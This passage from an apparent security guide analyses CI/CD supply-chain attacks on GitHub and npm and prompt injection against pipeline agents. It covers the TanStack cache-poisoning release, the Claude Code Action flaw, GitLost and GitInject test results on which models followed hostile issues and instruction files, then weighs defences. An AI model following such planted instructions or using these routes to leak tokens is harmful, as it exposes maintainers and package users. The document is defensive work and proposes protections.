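The altered files were in the cache for nearly eight hours before the release loaded them. A rule on `event_name` could have refused a token to the outsider's run that morning. But the evening's runs had different, legitimate claims, and no claim records where a job's cached files came from.

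The one sign that something was wrong, the failure of both workflow runs, came too late for npm to use. The registry received the first packages at 19:20:39, and the run that sent them failed eight seconds later. The second run failed six seconds after its packages arrived. If npm had held the packages until each run finished, the failure would have been another input of the kind that breaks the argument, though an unreliable one. Linsley counts it as luck that the malicious code broke the tests, since a more careful attacker could have left them passing.

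The maintainer also complains in his postmortem that npm's arrangement has "no per-publish review". Once a project has set it up, any code in the workflow can obtain permission to publish, which is the first premise of the argument.

The attack spread well beyond TanStack because the malicious packages collected credentials from the machines that installed them and used those credentials to infect other projects. SLSA puts the total at more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, the Mandiant investigators it brought in found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

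Attackers have kept taking over pipelines since then. In November, *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reported on a program that spread through stolen tokens and ran in the pipelines of more than 1,800 repositories, where it collected secrets and cloud credentials. The attack exploited an older assumption, that whoever presents a token is its rightful owner.

### Valid provenance and the dispute over its level

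The malicious TanStack packages also had valid provenance, but checking it was not independent of checking the publisher. Sigstore's certificate authority also issues certificates automatically. Like npm, it accepted an identity token from the release job, and it returned a certificate in the name of TanStack's release workflow. A user who verified the publisher and the provenance was relying on GitHub's description of the same job for both checks.

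How strong that provenance was supposed to be was disputed. In *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Kurmi (2026) wrote that the packages carried valid provenance at SLSA build level 3. Kurmi also called the attack the first documented npm worm, or self-spreading program, to produce packages with valid provenance. Several other reports gave the same level.

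The SLSA project disagrees about the level. It accepts that the signatures were valid, but says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. It held this position before the attack. SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023), written when npm's provenance entered public testing, described it as level 2 and offered a separate reusable workflow for projects that wanted level 3. The provenance itself doesn't contain a level, which may be how the mistake spread.

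The difference matters because teams would have little reason to adopt level 3 if it had failed. SLSA argues that level 3 would have blocked this route by isolating build caches and signing secrets. GitHub's ordinary runners isolated neither for TanStack.

The argument is convincing for this route because anyone can compare the published requirements with what happened, but it doesn't extend to every takeover. SLSA acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes every check. For example, a malicious package that the project chose as a dependency can get into the build without a shared cache. Level 3 also covers only the build, so if the project then publishes from a less protected job, code in that job can still request an identity token.

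Kurmi's more important point, with which SLSA agrees, is that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". Years earlier, the Open Source Security Foundation's *Build provenance for all package registries* had set the same boundary, calling the problem of determining people's intent "out of scope for build provenance".

### The agent as a confused deputy

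The TanStack attacker had to get foreign code into the release job. An attacker may not need to do that with an agent, because text alone can redirect the program that the team installed. In computer security, such a program has been called a confused deputy since 1988, when *The Confused Deputy* told what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

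Tymshare's customers used a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to that file, and the compiler then overwrote billing records that the customer had no permission to change.

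The compiler was a deputy with authority from one party and instructions from another. The operating system checked only the compiler's authority and could not determine which party a write was for.

The nightly agent is in the same position. Example-org gives it access to storage, and customers supply the text it works from. When the agent saves a file, the storage service checks the agent's service account. A customer who can't write to the bucket might still be able to control what the agent writes there.

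An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. The compiler had one field where a customer could name a file, and a programmer could have added a check there. The agent reads whole issues, and any sentence in them might affect any later action.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input can't influence results that have to be trustworthy. The nightly agent could never meet the strict form of that standard, because its whole task is to let customers' text influence the report. Its designers can only limit which of its actions the text can affect.

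A case at GitHub follows Hardy's pattern closely. In *GitLost*, research for the security company Noma, Levi found that an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones. The organisation had to be using GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in pipelines. The outsider never gained access to a private repository, but the agent already had access and disclosed the data. The failed assumption was that an agent could safely read private repositories while taking input from the public.

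### The flaw in Claude Code Action

In GitLost the agent gave away data, but a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action could have given an outsider the agent's own access. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, disclosed the flaw on June 1 in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026).

By default, only people who could already change a repository were supposed to be able to start the action there. But the action's check also treated every GitHub App, a type of account for automated tools, as having permission. Administrators normally choose which apps to install, but anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues in public repositories that never installed it. Only one of the action's two modes had a second check that the account belonged to a person.

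An outsider could therefore feed text to an agent that had extensive access. When the action starts, it normally sends the job's identity token to a service at Anthropic and receives an access token for the repository. By default, that access token allows changes to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. RyotaK found that a misled agent could reveal the information a job uses to request identity tokens. The outsider could have used that information to request an identity token in the job's place and exchange it for an access token.

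Anthropic's service would have had no grounds to refuse the request, because the identity token would have been genuine and its claims true. Both premises of the argument would therefore have held.

The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an outsider could have altered the action and through it reached the projects that use it. RyotaK documents a test commit made through the flaw but doesn't report anyone else using this route.

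RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, and Anthropic corrected the check four days later. Further repairs and newly found ways around them continued until April. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes:

- The action refuses apps by default in both modes.
- It ignores issues and comments that somebody edits after the run has been triggered.
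- It no longer publishes a summary of each run by default.
- It removes secrets from the environment of the programs the agent starts.

All four act before the exchange, either on the text that reaches the agent or on what the agent can access and reveal. RyotaK describes no change to the rule Anthropic's service uses to grant repository access. One would expect this from the argument, because the service had no better information to use.

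RyotaK found a separate weakness in an official example workflow for sorting new issues. The example let any GitHub user start the agent, since most people who file issues are outsiders. Anthropic's documentation called this setting risky and recommended very limited permissions, such as permission only to edit issues. RyotaK showed that even this was too much where a second workflow with more permissions treated issues from trusted users as safe. An outsider could use the first workflow to change such an issue after the trusted user had written it, and so influence the second workflow.

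Many repositories had copied the example. RyotaK now advises against the setting even for workflows with few permissions, and mentions having reported to Anthropic around 50 other ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. An administrator should take that number seriously, although it includes any flaws that have since been fixed.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Attackers had already exploited a similar configuration at Cline, which makes a coding agent. On February 17, 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports that the release stayed up for about eight hours and installed an extra program, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the release was unchanged.

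The problem began in December 2025, when Cline added a workflow in which an agent sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the runner. Cline had limited the workflow's permissions to reading code and editing issues, and assumed this would contain it. But the workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials. TanStack's maintainers would make the same assumption about a shared cache three months later. Cline now describes letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

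The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on February 9, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team assumed the exposed token was gone. That token still worked eight days later, when somebody used it to publish the release.

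Cline has since moved to federation and no longer keeps a permanent npm token. That would have prevented the last part of this incident but not the first, because a stolen identity token would have expired within minutes instead of lasting eight days. TanStack already published through federation when attackers crossed a shared cache into its release workflow, and they needed only six minutes. Cline also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, which addresses the route that the two incidents shared.

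### How often agents in pipelines can be misled

Individual incidents show that a takeover is possible, but not how easily it happens. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test how easily agent workflows can be taken over under realistic conditions. Each test creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real agent workflow and submits hostile content as an outsider would. GitInject then inspects the repository to see whether the attack worked, and deletes the repository afterward. When success depended on the content of a review, a language model judged the result and the researchers checked each verdict.

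They tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. They ran each combination five times per model and confirmed 15 of the 23.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Get a harmful change past the agent's review | 6 | 5 |
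| Find out private information | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's model bill | 4 | 4 |

Every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rate as high severity. The most serious attacks used instruction files. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and the agent then loads it as if the project's owners had written it.

How the hostile directions were delivered made a large difference. Seven of the nine models tested followed them from an instruction file, but six of the nine refused every attempt to steal data or sway a review through the text of a pull request or issue. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, also resisted the instruction files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest tested from Google, followed them.

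GitInject also casts some doubt on reassuring results from simulated tests. The researchers ran 69 comparable cases through three established benchmarks that simulate the agent's tools. In live runs, 14 of these attacks succeeded. AgentDojo, which Kodathala used to test his gateway, predicted four of the 14, and the other two benchmarks predicted none. Simulations lack much of what an attacker wants, such as a credential left on the runner's disk.

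The total of 15 out of 23 isn't a success rate for attacks in general, for several reasons:

- The researchers chose the attacks, and a combination counts as confirmed if even one of the models tested gave way. The finding about every provider therefore doesn't mean that every provider's best model failed.
- They changed the trigger of Google's workflow from its default to a riskier one, which Google documents with a warning. One of the credential thefts depended on that change.
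- Five runs are few. If an attack failed all five times, its true success rate could still be as high as 43%.
- The results apply to particular versions of models and workflows. The researchers told the providers about the weaknesses before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

The results are better for the nightly agent than the total suggests. It runs on main, so it loads only instruction files that the team has merged. Attackers can reach it through issue text, but only one of the six combinations that used issue text succeeded, and that was against GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

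Still, a fixed set of attacks is a poor test of how an agent would fare against a person who keeps trying. GitInject's issue attacks failed against all three Claude models it tested, but RyotaK misled Claude Code through the text of an issue. If each hostile issue had a 1% chance of misleading the agent, and someone filed one every day for a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%. The identity token would still match the rule when an attack succeeded.

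## Keeping untrusted code and agents away from the credentials

A federation rule can't detect a takeover, so further protection has to come from the design of the workflow and its credentials. A team can keep untrusted code out of the job that requests the token, hide the token from the agent, make a copied token less useful, or require a decision from outside the run.

### A separate job for the token request

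The steps in a job share its right to request identity tokens. Each job runs on its own runner, however, and a workflow can give `id-token: write` to one job and withhold it from the others.

A release workflow could build and test the software in one job without that permission, then pass the finished package to a second job that only publishes it. The second job should install no packages and restore no cached files. This makes the workflow more complicated because jobs have to pass data to each other explicitly, as Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu point out in *Granite*. The files they pass can also leak. Houwing (2026) mentions in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that researchers found tokens in files saved by the pipelines of Google, Microsoft and AWS projects.

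This separation would have stopped the malicious TanStack release the way it was carried out. The tests failed, so GitHub would have skipped a publishing job that depended on them, and the attacker's code in the test job would have had no permission to request a token. But if the malicious code had let the tests pass, it could have added itself to the package, and an uncompromised publishing job would have released that package.

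If the agent's job in the Claude Code Action case had lacked permission to obtain identity tokens, the agent couldn't have revealed how to request one. The team would then have needed another way to get the agent's changes into the repository, such as a later job that applies them.

### Caches and outside code

Jobs on separate runners can still affect each other through GitHub's build cache. Adnan Khan, who later reported the weakness at Cline, showed in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could write altered files to the cache, according to Houwing. That December, attackers used the cache to attack Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, and the project's own release workflow built two malicious versions of the library from cached files.

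GitHub has since closed the route that the TanStack attacker used. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that runs in the default branch's context can now read that branch's cache but not write to it if someone without write access to the repository can trigger them. TanStack's size-measuring workflow was one of these, so the restriction would have stopped it from leaving altered files for the release workflow. Affected workflows run a little slower unless the team adds a trusted workflow that fills the cache for them.

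GitHub's restriction on cache writes does not cover the nightly agent. Scheduled runs can still write to the cache, because the restriction depends on who can trigger a run and not on what the run reads. A customer's issue could mislead the agent into altering cached files, which build-agent.yml might load when it next builds the agent's image. A newer setting, `cache-mode`, lets teams restrict cache access themselves, and example-org should use it to stop the agent's job from writing to the cache. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes the setting as a least-privilege control.

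GitHub has also made it harder to run an outsider's code by mistake. Most workflows fetch their code with an action called checkout. Version 7 of checkout blocks code from a fork's pull request when the run has the original repository's privileges (GitHub, 2026). This would have stopped the TanStack attack at its first stage, provided the workflow fetched the code by a method that checkout detects. The protection doesn't cover code that a workflow downloads with another tool, code from an unrelated repository, or runs that an issue comment triggers. A team can also switch it off with the input `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`.

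GitHub later added the refusal to older versions of checkout. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that workflows using a movable label such as v4 received it automatically. Teams that had followed the usual advice and pinned the action to a fixed commit have to update it themselves.

Lockfiles make pinning easier by recording the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions call. In GitHub's preview of the feature, workflows run the recorded commit even if somebody moves the label (GitHub, 2026). This would have protected projects from the altered tj-actions release, but it would not have helped TanStack, where the malicious code came from the cache. GitHub (2026) also warns that locking a dependency doesn't show that it's safe, so a team still has to review each version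 before locking it.

Administrators can now also restrict who may start workflows and which events may trigger them, and GitHub checks these rules before a run begins (GitHub, 2026). Previously, someone with write access could edit a workflow file on their own branch and run the edited version. If TanStack had banned the event `pull_request_target`, the outsider's code would not have run with the repository's privileges. Some projects need that event to label or comment on outsiders' pull requests, so GitHub's March 2026 roadmap included a trial mode that lists the runs a rule would have blocked.

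### A workflow that another team owns

Example-org could also put the job that requests the token into a reusable workflow in a repository that another team maintains. The federation rule would then require `job_workflow_ref` to match that workflow. Someone who can change only the reports repository could call the shared workflow but couldn't add a step to it.

This means the reports team has to wait for the other team whenever it wants a change. The other team also has to treat everything the calling workflow supplies as untrusted, because the separation achieves nothing if the shared workflow runs a script from the reports repository.

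As SLSA argued, a shared workflow that isolated its cache and credentials would have blocked the route into TanStack's release. It would not have helped in the Claude Code Action case if the agent had run inside the shared workflow, alongside the credential.

### Granite and permissions for single steps

Some steps need so many of the same files that splitting them into jobs is impractical. Granite, the research system that Moazen and colleagues built, instead limits what each step can do with the shared GITHUB_TOKEN:

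1. When a job arrives, Granite removes the token from everything the steps can read and stores it in a controller, which runs in a separate container.
2. Before each step, the controller issues an identifier that works only during that step. The step finds it where the token would normally be, so the workflow needs no changes. GitHub doesn't accept the identifier.
3. The step's requests to GitHub pass through the controller, which works out what permission each one needs.
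4. If the step's policy includes that permission, the controller replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses.

A policy depends on both the step and the event that started the run. For example, tj-actions/changed-files has to read pull requests when a pull request started the run, but needs no permission after an ordinary push. To draft a policy, a team runs the workflow with trusted versions of its actions while Granite records the permissions each step uses. Somebody then has to review the draft. Because the policy identifies steps by their position, the team has to repeat this process when the job's structure changes.

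Moazen and colleagues first estimated how many jobs Granite could help. They examined 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from popular repositories and found that in 46.3% of the jobs, at least one step had a permission that only another step needed. That figure overstates the danger because many of the excess permissions only allow reading. When the team ran 39 jobs, 38 had excess permissions, but only 14 did after the team excluded permissions to read public data.

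They then tested the system itself:

- **Compatibility.** Of 48 varied jobs, 39 ran correctly both with and without Granite, and eight failed both ways. One failed only with Granite, which deliberately blocks the access to the machine's container system that the job needed.
- **Attacks.** Ten attacks through modified actions succeeded on the normal runner and failed under Granite. Seven of them also tried to bypass it. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not that nobody can find a way around it.
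- **Fewer steps with write access.** In 42 jobs with excess permissions, an average of six steps could write to the repository and only one needed to. Granite removed the right from the other five, or 83%.
- **Speed.** Steps took 7.9% longer on average.

Granite needs the organisation's own runners because nobody outside GitHub can modify the hosted ones. It also can't stop a malicious step from changing a file that a later, authorised step then commits.

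It would have changed neither incident, because it protects only the GITHUB_TOKEN. The TanStack attacker used an identity token, and an outsider exploiting the flaw in Claude Code Action would have used one too. For the nightly job, Granite could download the issues in one step and give the agent's step no GitHub permissions, but the model and storage credentials would need separate protection.

### A proxy that holds the credential

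An agent can't reveal a credential it never had, so a separate program, called a credential-holding proxy, can hold the credential instead. The proxy receives the agent's requests, adds the credential to the permitted ones and forwards them. GitHub built Agentic Workflows around this idea.

The agent runs in its own container, behind a firewall that limits which internet addresses it can reach. A proxy holds the key for the model provider, and a gateway in another container holds the credentials for the agent's tools. The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it, so it leaves its proposed changes in a queue. After the agent has exited, ordinary programs check the changes and remove secrets and unwanted links from the text. The workflow's author decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as three pull requests per run.

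GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usefulness. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's files, but any of these might expose something sensitive. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine with selected folders blanked out. A team that builds its own proxy has to make the same choices and keep the list of permitted calls up to date.

With such a proxy, the agent in Claude Code Action couldn't have revealed its repository token or the information for requesting an identity token. A misled agent could still have made any call the proxy allowed, including changes to the code if those were permitted. The proxy would not have helped TanStack, because publishing packages was the release job's normal task.

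GitHub's protections also depend on the workflow's author, because they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that the author adds, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* attributes the GitLost disclosure to a combination of untrusted input, read access to other repositories and a public place to write. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the attack, and read access is the easiest for most teams to remove.

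The firewall in Agentic Workflows runs on the same machine as the agent. In March 2026, ordinary GitHub-hosted runners let jobs connect to any address. GitHub planned a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, so it would keep working even if an attacker controlled the whole machine.

### Making a copied token less useful

If a token leaks, its scope limits the harm. If Claude Code Action's token had been limited to issues, an outsider could still have edited issues but couldn't have altered the action's code.

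If each workflow has its own service account, a token from one workflow doesn't carry another's access, and an administrator can disable one workflow without stopping the rest. But the administrator has more accounts and rules to maintain. Neither measure would have helped TanStack, since the attacker needed only the permission to publish.

A credential issuer can also tie an access token to a private key. RFC 9449, an IETF standard from 2023, describes one way to do this. The job creates a key pair and signs its request for the token, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. Each time the job uses the token, it must sign a new statement that includes the request's address and HTTP method. A thief who finds only the token in a log can't produce that signature. The issuer can also tie the token to a certificate, as OpenAI's certificate option does, so that the token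 works only for a client that holds the certificate's private key.

Both methods require support from every service that accepts the token, and they protect only against the use of copied tokens. Code inside the job can use the job's key or create its own before the exchange, so a bound token would not have stopped the TanStack attacker, whose code was already in the job. In Claude Code Action, an outsider would have stolen the means of requesting an identity token and could have tied the resulting access token to their own key. To prevent this, GitHub would have to bind the identity token itself, or the right to request it, to something that only the runner holds.

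The TanStack attacker showed that the short-lived credentials used in trusted publishing, npm's name for federation, can be exfiltrated. When npm introduced the feature nine months earlier, its owner, GitHub (2025), said these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

### Approval by a person

With the protections so far, programs decide whether to grant access to the credentials. A human reviewer can also consider facts that aren't in the token, such as whether the team planned a release today.

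Approval through a GitHub environment happens before the job starts, so it probably would not have stopped the TanStack release. In the Claude Code Action case, a reviewer who read the outsider's issue before the agent did might have noticed the instructions in it, but the agent saves little work if someone has to read every issue first.

With staged publishing, the workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a security key. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced this feature on May 22, eleven days after the TanStack release. If federated credentials had only allowed staging, the 84 malicious versions would have waited in the queue, and the maintainers could have seen that both workflow runs had failed.

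A maintainer can undo this protection by accident. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a package can now have several federation rules, and that npm accepts a request if any of them matches. A rule that permits only staging therefore doesn't stop a workflow from publishing directly if another rule allows it.

Projects that still use stored npm tokens can create ones that limit publishing to staging. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), these tokens can still deprecate versions and move labels such as `latest`, which determines the version most users receive. A thief could therefore point `latest` at an old release with a known flaw without anyone's approval. For projects that use federation instead, GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a separate permission for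 moving labels, which is off by default.

Approval has drawbacks. An urgent fix must wait until a maintainer is awake, and a project that releases every day needs someone available every day. People who approve the same request hundreds of times may also stop reading it. The second factor proves that a maintainer was present, but not that they looked at the package. TanStack's maintainer had just merged two changes, so he would have expected new versions in the queue and might have approved them without looking closely.

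It helps to make approval requests less often and include more information in them. npm disables the approval button until its malware scan has finished, so maintainers don't have to decide before then. GitHub holds suspicious-looking workflow runs until a repository owner approves them, TechRepublic reports. Owners have more reason to read these requests if they rarely see them.

Approval also has to come from somebody outside the workflow. GitHub's early defaults let workflows approve pull requests, and those approvals satisfied rules requiring approval. Houwing notes that in 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this but left the permissive option on. An administrator who relies on reviews to contain an agent should check that setting first.

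### What each protection would have changed

The verdicts for Claude Code Action concern what an outsider could have done with the flaw.

| Protection | Main cost | TanStack release | Claude Code Action flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate job for the token request | Jobs must pass files explicitly | Stopped, but only because the tests failed | Stopped, if the agent's job had no right to identity tokens |
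| Permissions per step (Granite) | Own runners and a policy for each job | No change; it doesn't cover identity tokens | No change, for the same reason |
| Cache that outsiders' runs can't write to | Slower runs for some workflows | Stopped; the altered files would not have reached the release | No change; the flaw didn't involve a cache |
| Refusal to fetch a fork's code | Some legitimate workflows need an exception | Stopped, if the workflow used checkout in a recognised way | No change; the outsider sent text, not code |
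| Lockfile for actions | Each update needs review | No change; the code came from the cache | No change |
| Reusable workflow owned by another team | Slower changes and a new trust root | Stopped, if it isolated its cache and credentials | No change if the agent ran inside it |
| Credential-holding proxy | A list of permitted calls to maintain | No change; publishing was permitted | Theft stopped, but permitted calls still possible |
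| Narrow scope and separate accounts | More accounts and rules | No change; the attacker needed only to publish | Less damage |
| Token bound to a key or certificate | Support needed at every service | No change; the code ran inside the job | No change; the outsider could have used a new key |
| Approval before the job | Someone must be available | Probably no change; the merge looked routine | Possibly stopped, if the reviewer read the issue |
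| Staged publishing with a second factor | A person for every release | Probably stopped | No change; it covers packages, not repositories |

No single protection would have reliably stopped both attacks, and a team that runs agents in the same repository as its releases is exposed to both kinds.

### What GitHub and npm changed in 2026

Many of these protections are new, and Houwing warns that many are optional for existing organisations, as earlier improvements were. In February 2023, GitHub made the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only by default, but only in new organisations and repositories. If example-org is older than that and never changed the setting, a workflow that doesn't specify its permissions may still receive a token that can write to almost everything in the repository.

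| Date in 2026 | Change | Does the owner have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | npm offers staged publishing | Yes, the workflow has to use a new command |
| June 18 | Version 7 of checkout refuses forks' code in privileged runs | Yes, unless the workflow uses a supported major-version label |
| June 26 | Runs that outsiders can trigger lose write access to the default branch's cache | No |
| July 28 | npm scans packages for malware when a project publishes them | No |
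| September 3 | npm allows several federation rules per package, with direct publishing as a separate permission | Yes, to allow direct publishing |
| September 10 | `cache-mode` restricts access to the cache | Yes |
| September 17 | Rules on who and what may start a workflow become generally available | Yes, for most rules |
| September 18 | npm offers tokens that can stage but not publish | Yes |
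| September 30 | Federated workflows can receive permission to move npm's version labels | Yes, it is off by default |
| October | npm federation rules expire if nobody publishes with them within 48 hours of their creation | No |
| October 28 | Lockfiles for actions become generally available | Yes, though an administrator can require them |
| November | Agentic Workflows becomes generally available | Yes, the team has to build its workflow with it |

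The September rules include one default, a block on `pull_request_target` that was due to start on November 2 (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*). The October change removes trusted publishing configurations that were never used (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). It doesn't remove a configuration that worked once and that the team has since forgotten.

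GitHub also aims to stop npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from being used for direct publishing, starting in January 2027. Projects that depend on these tokens will have to move to federation or staging.

### The nightly agent as four jobs

At present nightly-agent.yml does everything in one job, so a misled agent sits next to every credential. Example-org could split it into four:

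1. **collect** runs a short script that downloads the customers' issues and saves them to a file. It can read issues and nothing else.
2. **draft** runs the agent, which reads the file and writes a report. A proxy in a separate container obtains and holds the model credential. A firewall blocks every other address, and the agent can't write to the build cache.
3. **check** runs an ordinary program that tests the report's size and format and searches it for customers' names and email addresses. It has no credentials.
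4. **save** uploads the checked file to storage. It runs no agent, installs no packages and treats the report purely as data.

The draft and save jobs need separate service accounts. The draft job's account can only call models, through Anthropic's `workspace:inference` permission. The save job's account has Google's object-creator role.

The federation rules have to change too, because all four jobs have the same `workflow_ref`. A storage rule that checked only that claim would also accept a token from the draft job. The team can give the draft job an environment called `model` and the save job one called `storage`, then require the matching `environment` claim in each rule. Even if the agent broke out of its container and requested an identity token, the storage rule would reject the token because its `environment` claim wouldn't match.

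The earlier condition on `event_name` should stay, because limiting the storage environment to main is not enough. GitHub evaluates that limit against the default branch for `pull_request_target` runs, so a run started by an outsider's pull request could pass it.

| Job taken over | What the attacker could still do | What the attacker couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| collect | Copy the issues, leave some out, or add instructions for the agent | Call the model or write to storage |
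| draft | Write a false report, include one customer's details in it, and run up the model bill until the job's time limit | Write to storage, or contact other addresses while the firewall holds |
| check | Copy or alter the report, or pass a bad one | Use any of the outside accounts |
| save | Copy the report and add false files to the bucket until the access token expires | Read the issues, call the model, or delete or overwrite earlier reports |

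Anyone who can change nightly-agent.yml on main can undo these protections, so changes to that branch need a person's review. Moving the save job into a workflow that another team owns would add a second obstacle. Four jobs also take longer to start than one and leave more files to maintain, which matters little for a report that runs overnight.

The most likely form of takeover is still a misled agent in the draft job. The check can find an email address that shouldn't be there, but it can't detect a false statement that reads like a normal one, though an employee who knows the customers might. If that employee had to approve every report, they would probably be approving out of habit within weeks, so example-org could ask for approval only when somebody intends to act on the report, for example by refunding a customer.

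## Testing the setup, detecting misuse and responding

Before example-org relies on the four-job design, a reviewer should check that it refuses the requests it is meant to refuse. A report that arrives every morning shows that the rules admit the right jobs, but it would also arrive if they admitted every workflow on GitHub.

### Refusal tests

Suppose the federation rule for the draft job requires the subject to be `repo:example-org/reports:environment:model`, `workflow_ref` to hold the path of nightly-agent.yml on main, and `event_name` to be `schedule`. The reviewer starts test jobs in example-org's repositories. Each one has permission to request identity tokens, specifies the `model` environment, requests the right audience and sends Anthropic the same rule ID and service account as the real job.

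| Test run | Conditions it should fail |
|---|---|
| nightly-agent.yml on a feature branch | `workflow_ref`, `event_name` |
| A workflow in reports that a pull request starts | `workflow_ref`, `event_name` |
| tests.yml on main, on a schedule | `workflow_ref` |
| nightly-agent.yml on main, started by hand | `event_name` |
| A scheduled workflow in example-org/website | The subject, `workflow_ref` |

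A test job should differ from the real one in as few ways as possible. If the `tests.yml` job doesn't name the environment, its subject contains the branch instead, and Anthropic refuses it for that reason alone. The refusal therefore doesn't show whether the rule checks `workflow_ref`.

The environment's own settings can also hide a mistake in the rule. If GitHub allows only main to use the environment, the feature-branch job never starts and Anthropic never receives a request. To test the rule, the reviewer can make a temporary copy of it that names an unrestricted environment and points to a service account with no other use, then archive the copy.

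The reviewer has to look up the reason for each refusal in Anthropic's authentication history, which records a wrong subject as `match_subject_prefix`. The website workflow should be refused for that reason. tests.yml should be refused for a different one, and if its entry shows `match_subject_prefix`, the job didn't specify the environment. A refusal with no entry usually means that the rule ID was mistyped, so the test proves nothing. The real nightly job should succeed with the same IDs.

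OpenAI sorts failures into categories, and a good refusal test should end in a mapping error. A token verification error suggests a different problem, such as a wrong audience or an expired token. To find the cause, the reviewer can decode the token and compare its claims with the mapping, but OpenAI warns against pasting production tokens into third-party decoding tools.

On Google Cloud, the test job has to save the error message because the audit log may not record the failure. Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation* explains that the log omits exchanges that fail because of the caller's mistake, such as invalid credentials. The log would therefore omit an outsider's failed attempts as well.

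The reviewer should also test the limits on what the right jobs can access. A request for stored files made with the `workspace:inference` permission should fail with status 403. The save job's account should be unable to overwrite a test file, and the draft job should be unable to get the storage credential.

Some weaknesses are easier to find in the settings than by testing. Defakto's *Tutorial* on connecting its identity service to Anthropic has customers start with single-use checking off and accept identity tokens that last 24 hours. Those settings make a first connection easier, but a team may forget to tighten them later. Token lifetimes also depend on how somebody created the rule. Anthropic's guided set-up fills in 600 seconds, while its API defaults to 3,600.

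The team should repeat the tests whenever it edits a rule, renames the repository or changes an environment.

### Joining the records of a run

If an employee finds a strange report in the bucket, the administrator has to trace it to a run using evidence spread across several companies' records.

| Record | Useful fields | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run ID, commit, start and end times, outcome | GitHub |
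| Identity token | Token ID (`jti`), run ID, subject | The job, if the team has it save them |
| Exchange | Time, service account, result | The credential issuer |
| Action | Time, service account, file or request | The storage service or model provider |

The identity token connects the run to the exchange because it contains both the run ID and its own ID. A step in the job can save both IDs and the time just before each exchange, but it should never save the token itself.

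Google Cloud's logs cover the rest of the path in three kinds of entry. The first records the token exchange and contains the subject of GitHub's token. The second records that this subject obtained a credential for a particular service account. When the save job then acts through that account, the third can include both the account and the outside subject. Most services record less, but the subject `repo:example-org/reports:environment:storage` is the same every night. To identify the run, the administrator still has to match the times or have the save job put the run ID in each file's name. Code that had taken over the job could write a false run ID, so the administrator should check it against GitHub's record.

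The administrator has to turn on logging for Google's access-management service as well as its token service. Only some actions produce log entries, so it's worth checking that a test upload appears. Every exchange entry lists a permission called `sts.identityProviders.checkLogging` with `granted` set to false, even when the exchange succeeds. Google uses this permission to find out whether logging is on, so an alert that searched for `granted: false` would go off every night.

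A program can use one access token for many requests, so a log of token exchanges doesn't record each use. For example, Claude Code has a proxy that exchanges identity tokens for credentials in a customer's own cloud. Anthropic logs an event each time the proxy makes an exchange, but not when it reuses a credential it already has.

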